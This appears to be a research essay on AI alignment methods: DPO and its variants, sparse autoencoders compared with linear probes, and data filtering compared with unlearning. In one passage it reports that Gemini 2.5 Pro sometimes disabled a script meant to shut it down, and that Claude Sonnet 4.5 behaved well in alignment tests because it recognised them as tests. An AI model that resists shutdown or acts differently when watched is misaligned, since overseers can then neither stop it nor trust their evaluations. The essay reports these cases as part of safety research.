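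Industry could therefore develop a simple, useful method regardless of what academics were rewarding at the time. Academic reviewers would not necessarily have rejected RLHF, though. The 2017 paper appeared at NeurIPS, and it combined existing parts in a new way. Its formula for preferences dates from 1952, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's other roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

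### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the fact that the third step of RLHF has an exact mathematical solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model π* takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, scored 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If β is 0.5, the factors are e² ≈ 7.4 and 1, so the ideal model gives the better answer 88 per cent of the time. If β is 1, this falls to 73 per cent, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is larger.

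Nobody can calculate the ideal model this way in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. But the formula also works in reverse. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one can rearrange it to recover the score from the model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The prediction of people's choices depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels. In the example with β = 0.5, the difference is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), which is 1, the gap between the original scores. Developers can therefore train the language model on the comparisons directly and treat its own probabilities as the scores. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, let

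g = log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]

The DPO loss for that pair, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(βg)

The quantity g measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model. It is 0 at the start, which gives a loss of 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, g rises to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

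DPO needs neither a reward model nor a value model, and the language model doesn't have to generate answers during training. However, DPO learns only from a fixed collection of answers, whereas PPO gets feedback on the answers the model currently gives.

Academic rewards don't always favour elaborate methods. DPO was new and simpler than what it replaced, and NeurIPS made the paper a runner-up for its outstanding paper award. A simple method can evidently be rewarded for novelty if the simplification itself is clever. The chatbot team from the introduction couldn't have been rewarded in this way, because they only collected more data and removed the careless comparisons.

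### What the variants change

Researchers soon proposed dozens of modifications to the DPO loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces it with

(g − 1/(2β))²

The DPO loss always falls as the gap g between two answers grows, so training can keep widening the gap long after the model has learned which answer people prefer. IPO instead sets a target for g. When β is 0.1, the target is 5, and the loss rises again if g goes beyond it.

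Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. With L₁ and L₂ for the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) in the preferred and rejected answers, its loss is

−log σ(βL₁ − βL₂ − γ)

Averaging stops an answer's length from directly affecting its score, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. Other variants need different data. *InSPO* (2025), which presents another variant, explains that Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses judgements of single answers, so developers don't need pairs.

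Some of the later variants fix problems with earlier ones. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO needed almost no tuning, but others found that its results depended on β. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two variants, β-DPO and ε-DPO, that adjust β automatically during training. SimPO has two parameters to set, β and γ, which *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces with a single number that researchers can calculate from the data. These fixes address real problems, but that doesn't establish whether the resulting methods produce better models.

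### Preference training under equal conditions

Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with PPO and with DPO on each of five preference datasets, then scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO did better on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety gain came entirely from one dataset of chatbot conversations, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms' safety scores differed by less than a point.

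The choice of data made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 different datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A dataset of 61,000 comparisons judged by a language model gave the best result, about 4 points above one with 500,000 comparisons taken from the web. For that best dataset, averaging the judge's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, instead of using one overall rating, raised the result by 0.7 points, as much as changing the algorithm did. These results support the view that careful work on data deserves more credit, although comparing the best and worst of 14 datasets exaggerates what a sensible developer would gain by choosing well.

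Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did the most careful tuning. They compared DPO with seven alternatives, trying at least 24 combinations of β and learning rate for each method. On a simple summarising task, all eight did about equally well. On a harder test of following instructions, with a model of 8 billion parameters, the methods fell into two groups. The four that use only the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, won 19.0 to 21.5 per cent of comparisons with a strong reference model. The four that push each answer's score up or down separately won 13.5 to 17.3 per cent. The same division appeared with a second model of similar size but was unclear with a smaller one.

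DPO had the lowest score in its group on that test, but the differences within the group were about as large as the margins of error. One feature of the loss therefore mattered, and DPO already had it. Gorbatovski and colleagues also improved odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a published method that was meant to save effort by merging supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Merging the two stages had made the method worse: when they separated them again, its score on another instruction-following benchmark rose from 14.8 to 24.1, compared with 23.4 for DPO.

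*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the widest recent comparison of DPO variants. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems using DPO and 19 variants, with five runs of each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. Li also compared some of the methods across model sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved.

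| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst method in the table at the two smaller sizes and the best at the largest. A research group that can afford only small models could therefore reject a method that would help a large one, or promote one that wouldn't. Earlier comparisons could easily have missed such a reversal. For example, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Li, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs but used only one model size.

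Li found that none of the 19 variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, but a variant needed an advantage of roughly 6 points to reach significance. The threshold was that high because testing 19 variants at once requires a strict standard, and because DPO's own results varied considerably between runs. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, which was not enough. The experiment rules out large improvements at that model size, but not an improvement of 2 points, which a developer might be very happy with.

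Li also gave every method the same learning rate instead of tuning each one separately, which can make a re-test as unfair to new methods as the original papers were to old ones. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's performance depends strongly on the learning rate and β, and concluded that researchers need to tune both for each model, dataset and goal. SimPO may have suffered most from fixed settings, because its inventors recommend a much larger β than the 0.1 that Li lists.

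Li's results also partly reflect formatting. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it appears in the expected form, and SimPO's largest model was unusually good at producing that form. On harder mathematics problems, five of the methods were within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with a spread of 19.3 points on the school problems. None of these tests measures whether a variant makes a model more honest or less likely to cause harm, which is what alignment researchers most need to know.

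Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested IPO, KTO, ORPO and one other variant on two product-review writing tasks, found none consistently better than DPO, and used plain DPO for the rest of the project. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), by contrast, reports a large difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms. With the same rewards and training budget, models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) called software functions correctly 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.4 per cent for PPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their scores, so it does not need a value model. It came from the Chinese company DeepSeek and is another new method that is simpler than the one it replaced.

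### What leading laboratories report using

Detailed training recipes come mostly from developers that release their models' weights. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best of several sampled answers, and DPO. It had also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta made two small changes to DPO. One, an extra term that keeps the model likely to give the preferred answers, resembled a modification from a recent paper. Alibaba's 2024 report on Qwen 2.5 describes DPO followed by GRPO, and DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1 in 2025.

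These reports are more than a year old, and companies with closed models publish much less about their algorithms. The three recipes use few of the named variants of DPO, which suggests that laboratories either found them unhelpful or never tried them. Meta's extra term shows that a laboratory can adopt one useful piece of the literature on variants without adopting the rest.

### Why there are so many variants

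A novelty premium would explain why researchers keep publishing variants with small gains. A new loss function is easier to present as novel than careful data work, even though Ivison and colleagues found that data mattered more. But data work does get published, since the same team had 14 public datasets to choose from. None of these studies measured whether researchers spend more time on losses than on data.

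Low costs would lead researchers with small budgets to produce many loss variants even if reviewers cared only about usefulness. Li's whole study, with about 240 training runs, took 235 GPU-hours, or roughly one hour per run. A student can change one line of the DPO loss and test it in an afternoon. Collecting tens of thousands of human comparisons costs far more, and so does testing a method on a very large model.

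The variants may also be the result of an ordinary search for something better. DPO had known weaknesses, such as a tendency to favour long answers, and nobody could tell in advance which modification would fix them, so most attempts were likely to fail. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* applies the same approach to reinforcement learning, comparing sixteen algorithms, from simple to complex, after an earlier paper had argued that PPO was unsuitable for RLHF. Such a search needs little computing but a lot of people's time. If 50 teams each spend six months on a variant, they use 25 team-years of work, which is a lot for gains that are hard to detect in re-tests.

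An efficient search would also record its failures and slow down as returns fell. Researchers were still proposing variants of DPO in 2026, over a year after Gorbatovski and colleagues first reported that the differences between methods often vanished with equal tuning. That fits a novelty premium somewhat better than an efficient search. But researchers may reasonably have doubted that results from 8-billion-parameter models apply to larger ones, and SimPO's reversal gives that doubt some support.

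A review could check how thoroughly each paper proposing a DPO variant tuned DPO itself, as McGreivy and Hakim did for baselines in fluid dynamics. This would show how many of the claimed gains were real. To test whether the pressure for novelty in particular led to weak baselines, the review would also have to compare these papers with ones that improved an existing method's data or settings. If both groups neglected their baselines equally, the more likely cause would be the general pressure to report improvements.

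## Case history: sparse autoencoders in interpretability

In 2023 and 2024, sparse autoencoders became the most fashionable tool for studying the internals of language models. In early 2025, three studies compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better. As with the DPO variants, there were many versions of one technique and few strong baselines. In this case, though, companies led much of the work and published a good deal of it without conference review.

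Sparse autoencoders are a tool in mechanistic interpretability, which aims "to understand neural networks through causal explanations" (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers look for the internal steps that produce a model's behaviour, then change those steps to see whether the behaviour changes too. Alignment researchers hope this will reveal problems that a model's answers conceal, such as when a model behaves well only in tests.

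### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model used in most of the studies below, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it may be high for several unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the model uses more concepts than the list has numbers. It would then have to represent each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers, and let the directions overlap.

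A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

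‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the feature values, and λ sets its size.

Suppose the model has only two activations and the autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations (1.8, 2.4) exactly with 1.8 of A plus 2.4 of B, or with 3 of C alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.42 for A and B together and 0.30 for C, so training favours C. If C is active whenever the text is about cooking, a researcher can identify the subject from one value.

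The penalty also distorts the result slightly. The loss is lowest when C is 2.95 instead of 3, because the smaller value reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 to the error. Some later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values, while JumpReLU autoencoders penalise the number of active features instead of the size of their values.

Real autoencoders are far larger. One that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, of which 114 are active on average. Researchers usually have another language model read the texts that activate a feature and suggest a label. Peng and colleagues describe a "Byzantine Empire" feature that responds to English, French and Spanish passages. Researchers can also steer a model by raising a feature's value while the model writes.

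### The simple rival

A linear probe detects one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. To detect harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the model's activations on each, and fits the weights w and constant b in

p = σ(w·x + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful and σ is the function that converted scores into probabilities in preference training. This is ordinary logistic regression. An even simpler version, difference in means, subtracts the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones and uses the result as w.

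A probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,585 parameters, while the 131,000-feature autoencoder has about 940 million. But the probe needs labelled examples and tests only for what the researcher thought to look for. An autoencoder trains without labels, and its catalogue of features might include something nobody was looking for.

### How the method spread

Sparse autoencoders were not new in 2023. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) traces them to 2011 lecture notes, and Peng and colleagues trace the TopK design to a 2014 paper. In 2017, a team of academics trained them on word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent words, to make those vectors easier to interpret.

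In autumn 2023, Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham reported that autoencoders trained on small language models had found features with clear meanings, such as Arabic text. By April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. In May, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. It also briefly let the public use a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified the feature for it. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 in June. That summer, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders whose training took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

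New sparse autoencoder designs appeared every few months. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight published between October 2023 and December 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced five of them, and two more came from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda. Neel Nanda leads DeepMind's interpretability team and mentors in MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research.

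Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoder designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. This is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the features match the concepts the model uses, and nobody has a list of those concepts to check against. Before their own study, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers reporting that sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task.

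The researchers who took up sparse autoencoders were somewhat cut off from others who could have told them about earlier work. In "Mechanistic?" (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described how mechanistic interpretability developed alongside an older academic community that studied language models and published at language technology conferences. They distinguished four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a claim about causes, and the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a community with roots in AI alignment, or to interpretability research as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe connected the confusion over the term to a divide between the two communities, and reported the complaint that the newer one rediscovered methods the older one already knew.

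The history of sparse autoencoders fits that complaint. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the academic side, though, and they didn't count how often rediscovery happens. Rediscovery may also do little harm, since an old method can be very useful on a new kind of model. But it complicates any account of method novelty, because a technique can get credit for being new when its audience doesn't know the earlier literature. The older community had also been using linear probes for years, so its reviewers might have asked sooner for a comparison with one.

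### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders against other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features. In the detection task, each method judged whether a passage contained a concept. The score is the chance that a method rates a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

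In the steering task, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a low rating on any of them greatly reduces the overall score. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero.

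| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction learned for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
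| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered much better than any other method, and the autoencoder was far behind fine-tuning. The linear probe steered even worse than the autoencoder, so a direction that detects a concept well may be useless for producing it. The autoencoder scored poorly at detection partly because of its labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but this was barely higher than the score from counting words.

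Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1 and presented it as a rival to autoencoders, so their paper, known for showing that simple baselines win, also introduced a new method. Among the methods that edit activations, ReFT-r1 came closest to the performance of prompting and fine-tuning.

### Probing under difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for situations where autoencoders ought to help. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They trained probes on autoencoder feature values from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five standard methods trained on the raw activations.

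Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods as a practitioner would, to avoid counting wins that were due to luck. For each task, they picked the standard method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the options. When data was plentiful, this process selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including the probes slightly lowered the average test score.

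Sparse autoencoders did not help when examples were scarce, one answer was rare, or some of the labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

A stronger baseline also removed much of an apparent success. Probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent of tasks when both used only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every token, that share rose to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent once the standard methods could use every token too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but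 that promising results had repeatedly misled them in this way.

They also compared the eight designs. Newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvements in reconstruction had produced little measurable benefit on these tasks.

One reader objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a probe in this comparison. For example, a model may have no single feature for whether one sentence follows from another, whereas a probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. This is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that the features are wrong, but the probe is still the better tool for detecting a particular concept.

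### Detecting harmful requests

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task closer to alignment, detecting whether a user wants to do harm. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's safety training. The researchers also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. To test whether each method generalized, they used another 3,850 with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

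Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do well on the new prompts, since a probe built on a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. But the ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on those prompts, and the autoencoder probes did not match it. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples, while those that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

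The probe was nearly perfect, so an autoencoder could at best have tied with it. The comparison was also slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had helped to clean the data. One of the autoencoder features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find similar flaws in their own datasets, then found that logistic regression could reveal them too.

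In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they would give lower priority to basic research on autoencoders. They based the decision on these results and on other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning. They also speculated that the field had over-invested in the method.

### Better features and unknown concepts

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to what the model reads, and others mainly change what it writes. One feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". Another feature raised the probability of "hair", and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

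They gave each feature an output score by turning it up after a neutral prompt and measuring how likely the model became to write the words associated with it. They then discarded features with low scores. The table shows steering scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, run by Arad and colleagues without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
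| Autoencoder, with filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. Filtering raised the score by 86 per cent at one layer and 21 per cent at the other compared with their own unfiltered run, so the rest of the gain came from other differences in the set-up. Filtering also seems to have made the test easier, because each concept in AxBench came from a feature, and discarding the feature removes its concept from the average. The scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. The result still shows that some features steer much better than AxBench suggested.

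Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead, matching features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the best 50 matches for each forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the autoencoder did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. However, LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while the autoencoder was scored on concepts selected because it represented them well. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier.

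The two papers disagree about the remedy, because Jørgensen and Hansen found that Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference. In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reported that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer either. An autoencoder often splits a concept among several similar features, and the paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. Better selection has evidently helped, but Jørgensen and Hansen's approach needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders was that they didn't need labels.

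Peng and colleagues offered a different defence, arguing that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has named than to detecting or producing a named concept, which was the task in the failed tests. Given thousands of headlines and their click counts, for example, an autoencoder can list features that predict clicks. Researchers have used the same approach to identify the concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of verse.

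This distinction fits the record well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known. The research on addition and verse used transcoders, a related method that they count as a kind of autoencoder. Claims of discovery also need a baseline, such as having a language model read the headlines and propose its own explanations, then testing whether those hold up better than the autoencoder's. It is also hard to treat the features as the model's true concepts. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large example only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Unstable features can still lead to good hypotheses, but failing to find a dangerous concept among them would be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

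### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

On 1 December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on current models that stands in for it, and measure their progress on that task. They would try the simplest methods first.

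In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to study its activations. In another example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. They found that direction with a simple steering method, and autoencoders did no better.

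The DeepMind team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, thought it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks than by improving reconstruction. It also saw a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own members, towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future AI, which may look very different from current models. Gao also pointed to progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By late 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though in models trained from scratch to be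 easy to interpret.

Gao identified an incentive problem that differs from the usual complaint about novelty. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest available tests of an explanation, so progress means passing slightly stricter tests than before. A paper reporting such progress looks no more impressive than its predecessors, so nobody wants to write it. Gao proposed that the field give more credit for rigour. One commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that a smaller goal, getting more reliable answers about a model, is hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability.

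In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), yogesh argued that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but have to compete with methods that skip it, so only projects that improve a score survive, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh's example was Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released that month, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledged that the translator might describe things the activations don't contain. In *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, another critic asked how pragmatic interpretability could do more than strengthen existing safety plans, whereas a complete understanding might provide guarantees.

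These objections would be stronger if the pragmatic approach ruled out research aimed at understanding, but the DeepMind team said some of the field should continue that research. The team was arguing about where an additional researcher would be most useful. That depends partly on how long the world has before AI becomes dangerous, which no test of autoencoders can settle. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both sides, argues that each is right about something important but also misses something.

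### Why so many people chose autoencoders

Peer review is unlikely to have started the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. Anthropic published its autoencoder research on its own website, and Smith and colleagues released their negative results as informal notes that they didn't think suitable for a paper. Yet companies produced a series of new designs whose practical advantages were hard to detect, much as academics had done with DPO. Researchers evidently publish variants even when they don't have to satisfy conference reviewers.

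Researchers' taste is one possible explanation, supported by the DeepMind team's admission and consistent with the 2022 argument that people who go into research prefer interesting work. Companies can also reward novelty, because a chatbot that keeps bringing up a bridge attracts more attention than a well-fitted logistic regression. A convenient measure of progress probably mattered too. Researchers could improve reconstruction month after month, and Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts that people will put effort into what is measured. They would have had this incentive even if nobody cared about novelty.

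The enthusiasm may also have been a reasonable bet that attracted too many people. A complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts would have been extremely valuable, and nobody could know in 2023 that autoencoders would fall short. In Kitcher's model, researchers who want credit leave a crowded approach because each newcomer reduces everyone's share. Here the crowd may have made the approach more attractive. By late 2024, a newcomer could download trained autoencoders, browse their labelled features on a public website and find a mentor who knew the method. Training programmes that make it easier to start research can concentrate people on one method even when novelty earns no extra reward.

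It is unclear how far funders encouraged the same tendency. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for AxBench, so at least some of its money went to testing sparse autoencoders.

Much of the correction came from people who had helped develop the method. Rajamanoharan, the lead author of two of the eight designs, co-authored both the probing study and DeepMind's negative results with Nanda. The probing study was a MATS project. Researchers with secure jobs and established reputations perhaps find it easier to publish such results than a student whose thesis depends on the method. Such results could also earn academic credit, since ICML published Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025. Still, the large comparisons came more than a year after the excitement began, although linear probes had been available all along.

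University groups in Israel and Denmark kept improving autoencoder steering after DeepMind turned to other work. Academia's preference for novelty could explain this, because a better way to select features is publishable. But Gemma Scope is free and runs on modest hardware, so autoencoders are also one of the few interpretability tools a small group can study without access to a frontier model.

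## Case history: filtering training data or unlearning it afterwards

Linear probes, which beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, take very little compute to try. Filtering training data is an equally simple idea, but testing it properly requires training a language model from scratch. Developers who don't want a model to help anyone make a biological weapon can remove documents on the subject before training. Alternatively, they can train on everything and then use unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model forget the subject.

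Academics wrote far more about unlearning than about filtering, yet the effects of filtering lasted much longer in the largest public comparison of the two. Researchers may have passed over filtering because they preferred more inventive methods, or because few universities can afford the computing power to train large models.

### Training a model to forget

Circuit breaking is one of the stronger unlearning methods. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, chose it as the main rival to filtering because earlier tests had found it the hardest to undo. It needs a "forget" set of documents on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of harmless ones. Let h be the activations that a passage produces in the original model, and h′ the activations it produces in the model being changed. In outline, training tries to make two quantities small:

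‖h′ − h‖ for passages in the retain set

max(0, cos(h′, h)) for passages in the forget set

The first keeps the model's processing of harmless text unchanged. The second uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a forget passage originally produces the activations (3, 4). Before training, the old and new activations are the same, so the cosine is 1. If training changes the new activations to (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and the later layers no longer receive the pattern they normally use to answer questions on the subject.

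Circuit breaking changes only small sets of added weights, which O'Brien and colleagues attached at six layers. A university group can download an open-weight model and apply circuit breaking to it without repeating any of the original training.

Researchers can often recover knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned.

### How unlearning grew and what its benchmarks measured

Research on unlearning began with privacy, where the aim was to delete a person's records from a trained model, and spread quickly to language models. A critical paper from October 2024 refers readers to ten surveys of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues cite 16 papers with methods for suppressing knowledge in language models, all but two of them from 2024 or 2025. Their list of open studies of filtering for safety is much shorter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,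 describe filtering as mostly neglected in the literature. People who publish on filtering have some interest in calling it neglected, and one paper's citations don't cover the whole literature, but the imbalance is large.

Unlearning benchmarks usually give one score for forgetting and another for keeping everything else. In TOFU, a popular benchmark, researchers train a model on facts about invented authors and then try to remove some of those facts. *GUARD* (2025) presents a newer method and reports results for six earlier ones, which the table shows for a model with 7 billion parameters.

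| | Forget quality (higher is better) | General usefulness (higher is better) | Overlap with the answers to be forgotten (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.007 | 0.664 | 0.861 |
| Model never trained on those facts | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.379 |
| Six earlier unlearning methods | 0.007–0.029 | 0.654–0.666 | 0.706–0.829 |

None of the six methods came close to the model that had never seen the facts. *GUARD*'s developers had little reason to tune rival methods carefully, so the results may make those methods look worse than they are. The model in the second row matters more here because it is in effect a filtered model. The benchmark uses filtering as the ideal for unlearning to match, so a paper can compare a dozen unlearning methods without addressing whether a developer should have filtered instead.

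Another benchmark, WMDP, tests weapons-related knowledge through multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on its biology questions, against 25 per cent for guessing. A method could therefore lower the score by disrupting the model's test-taking tricks without removing its knowledge of biology. The team removed questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and used a version that scores each answer separately.

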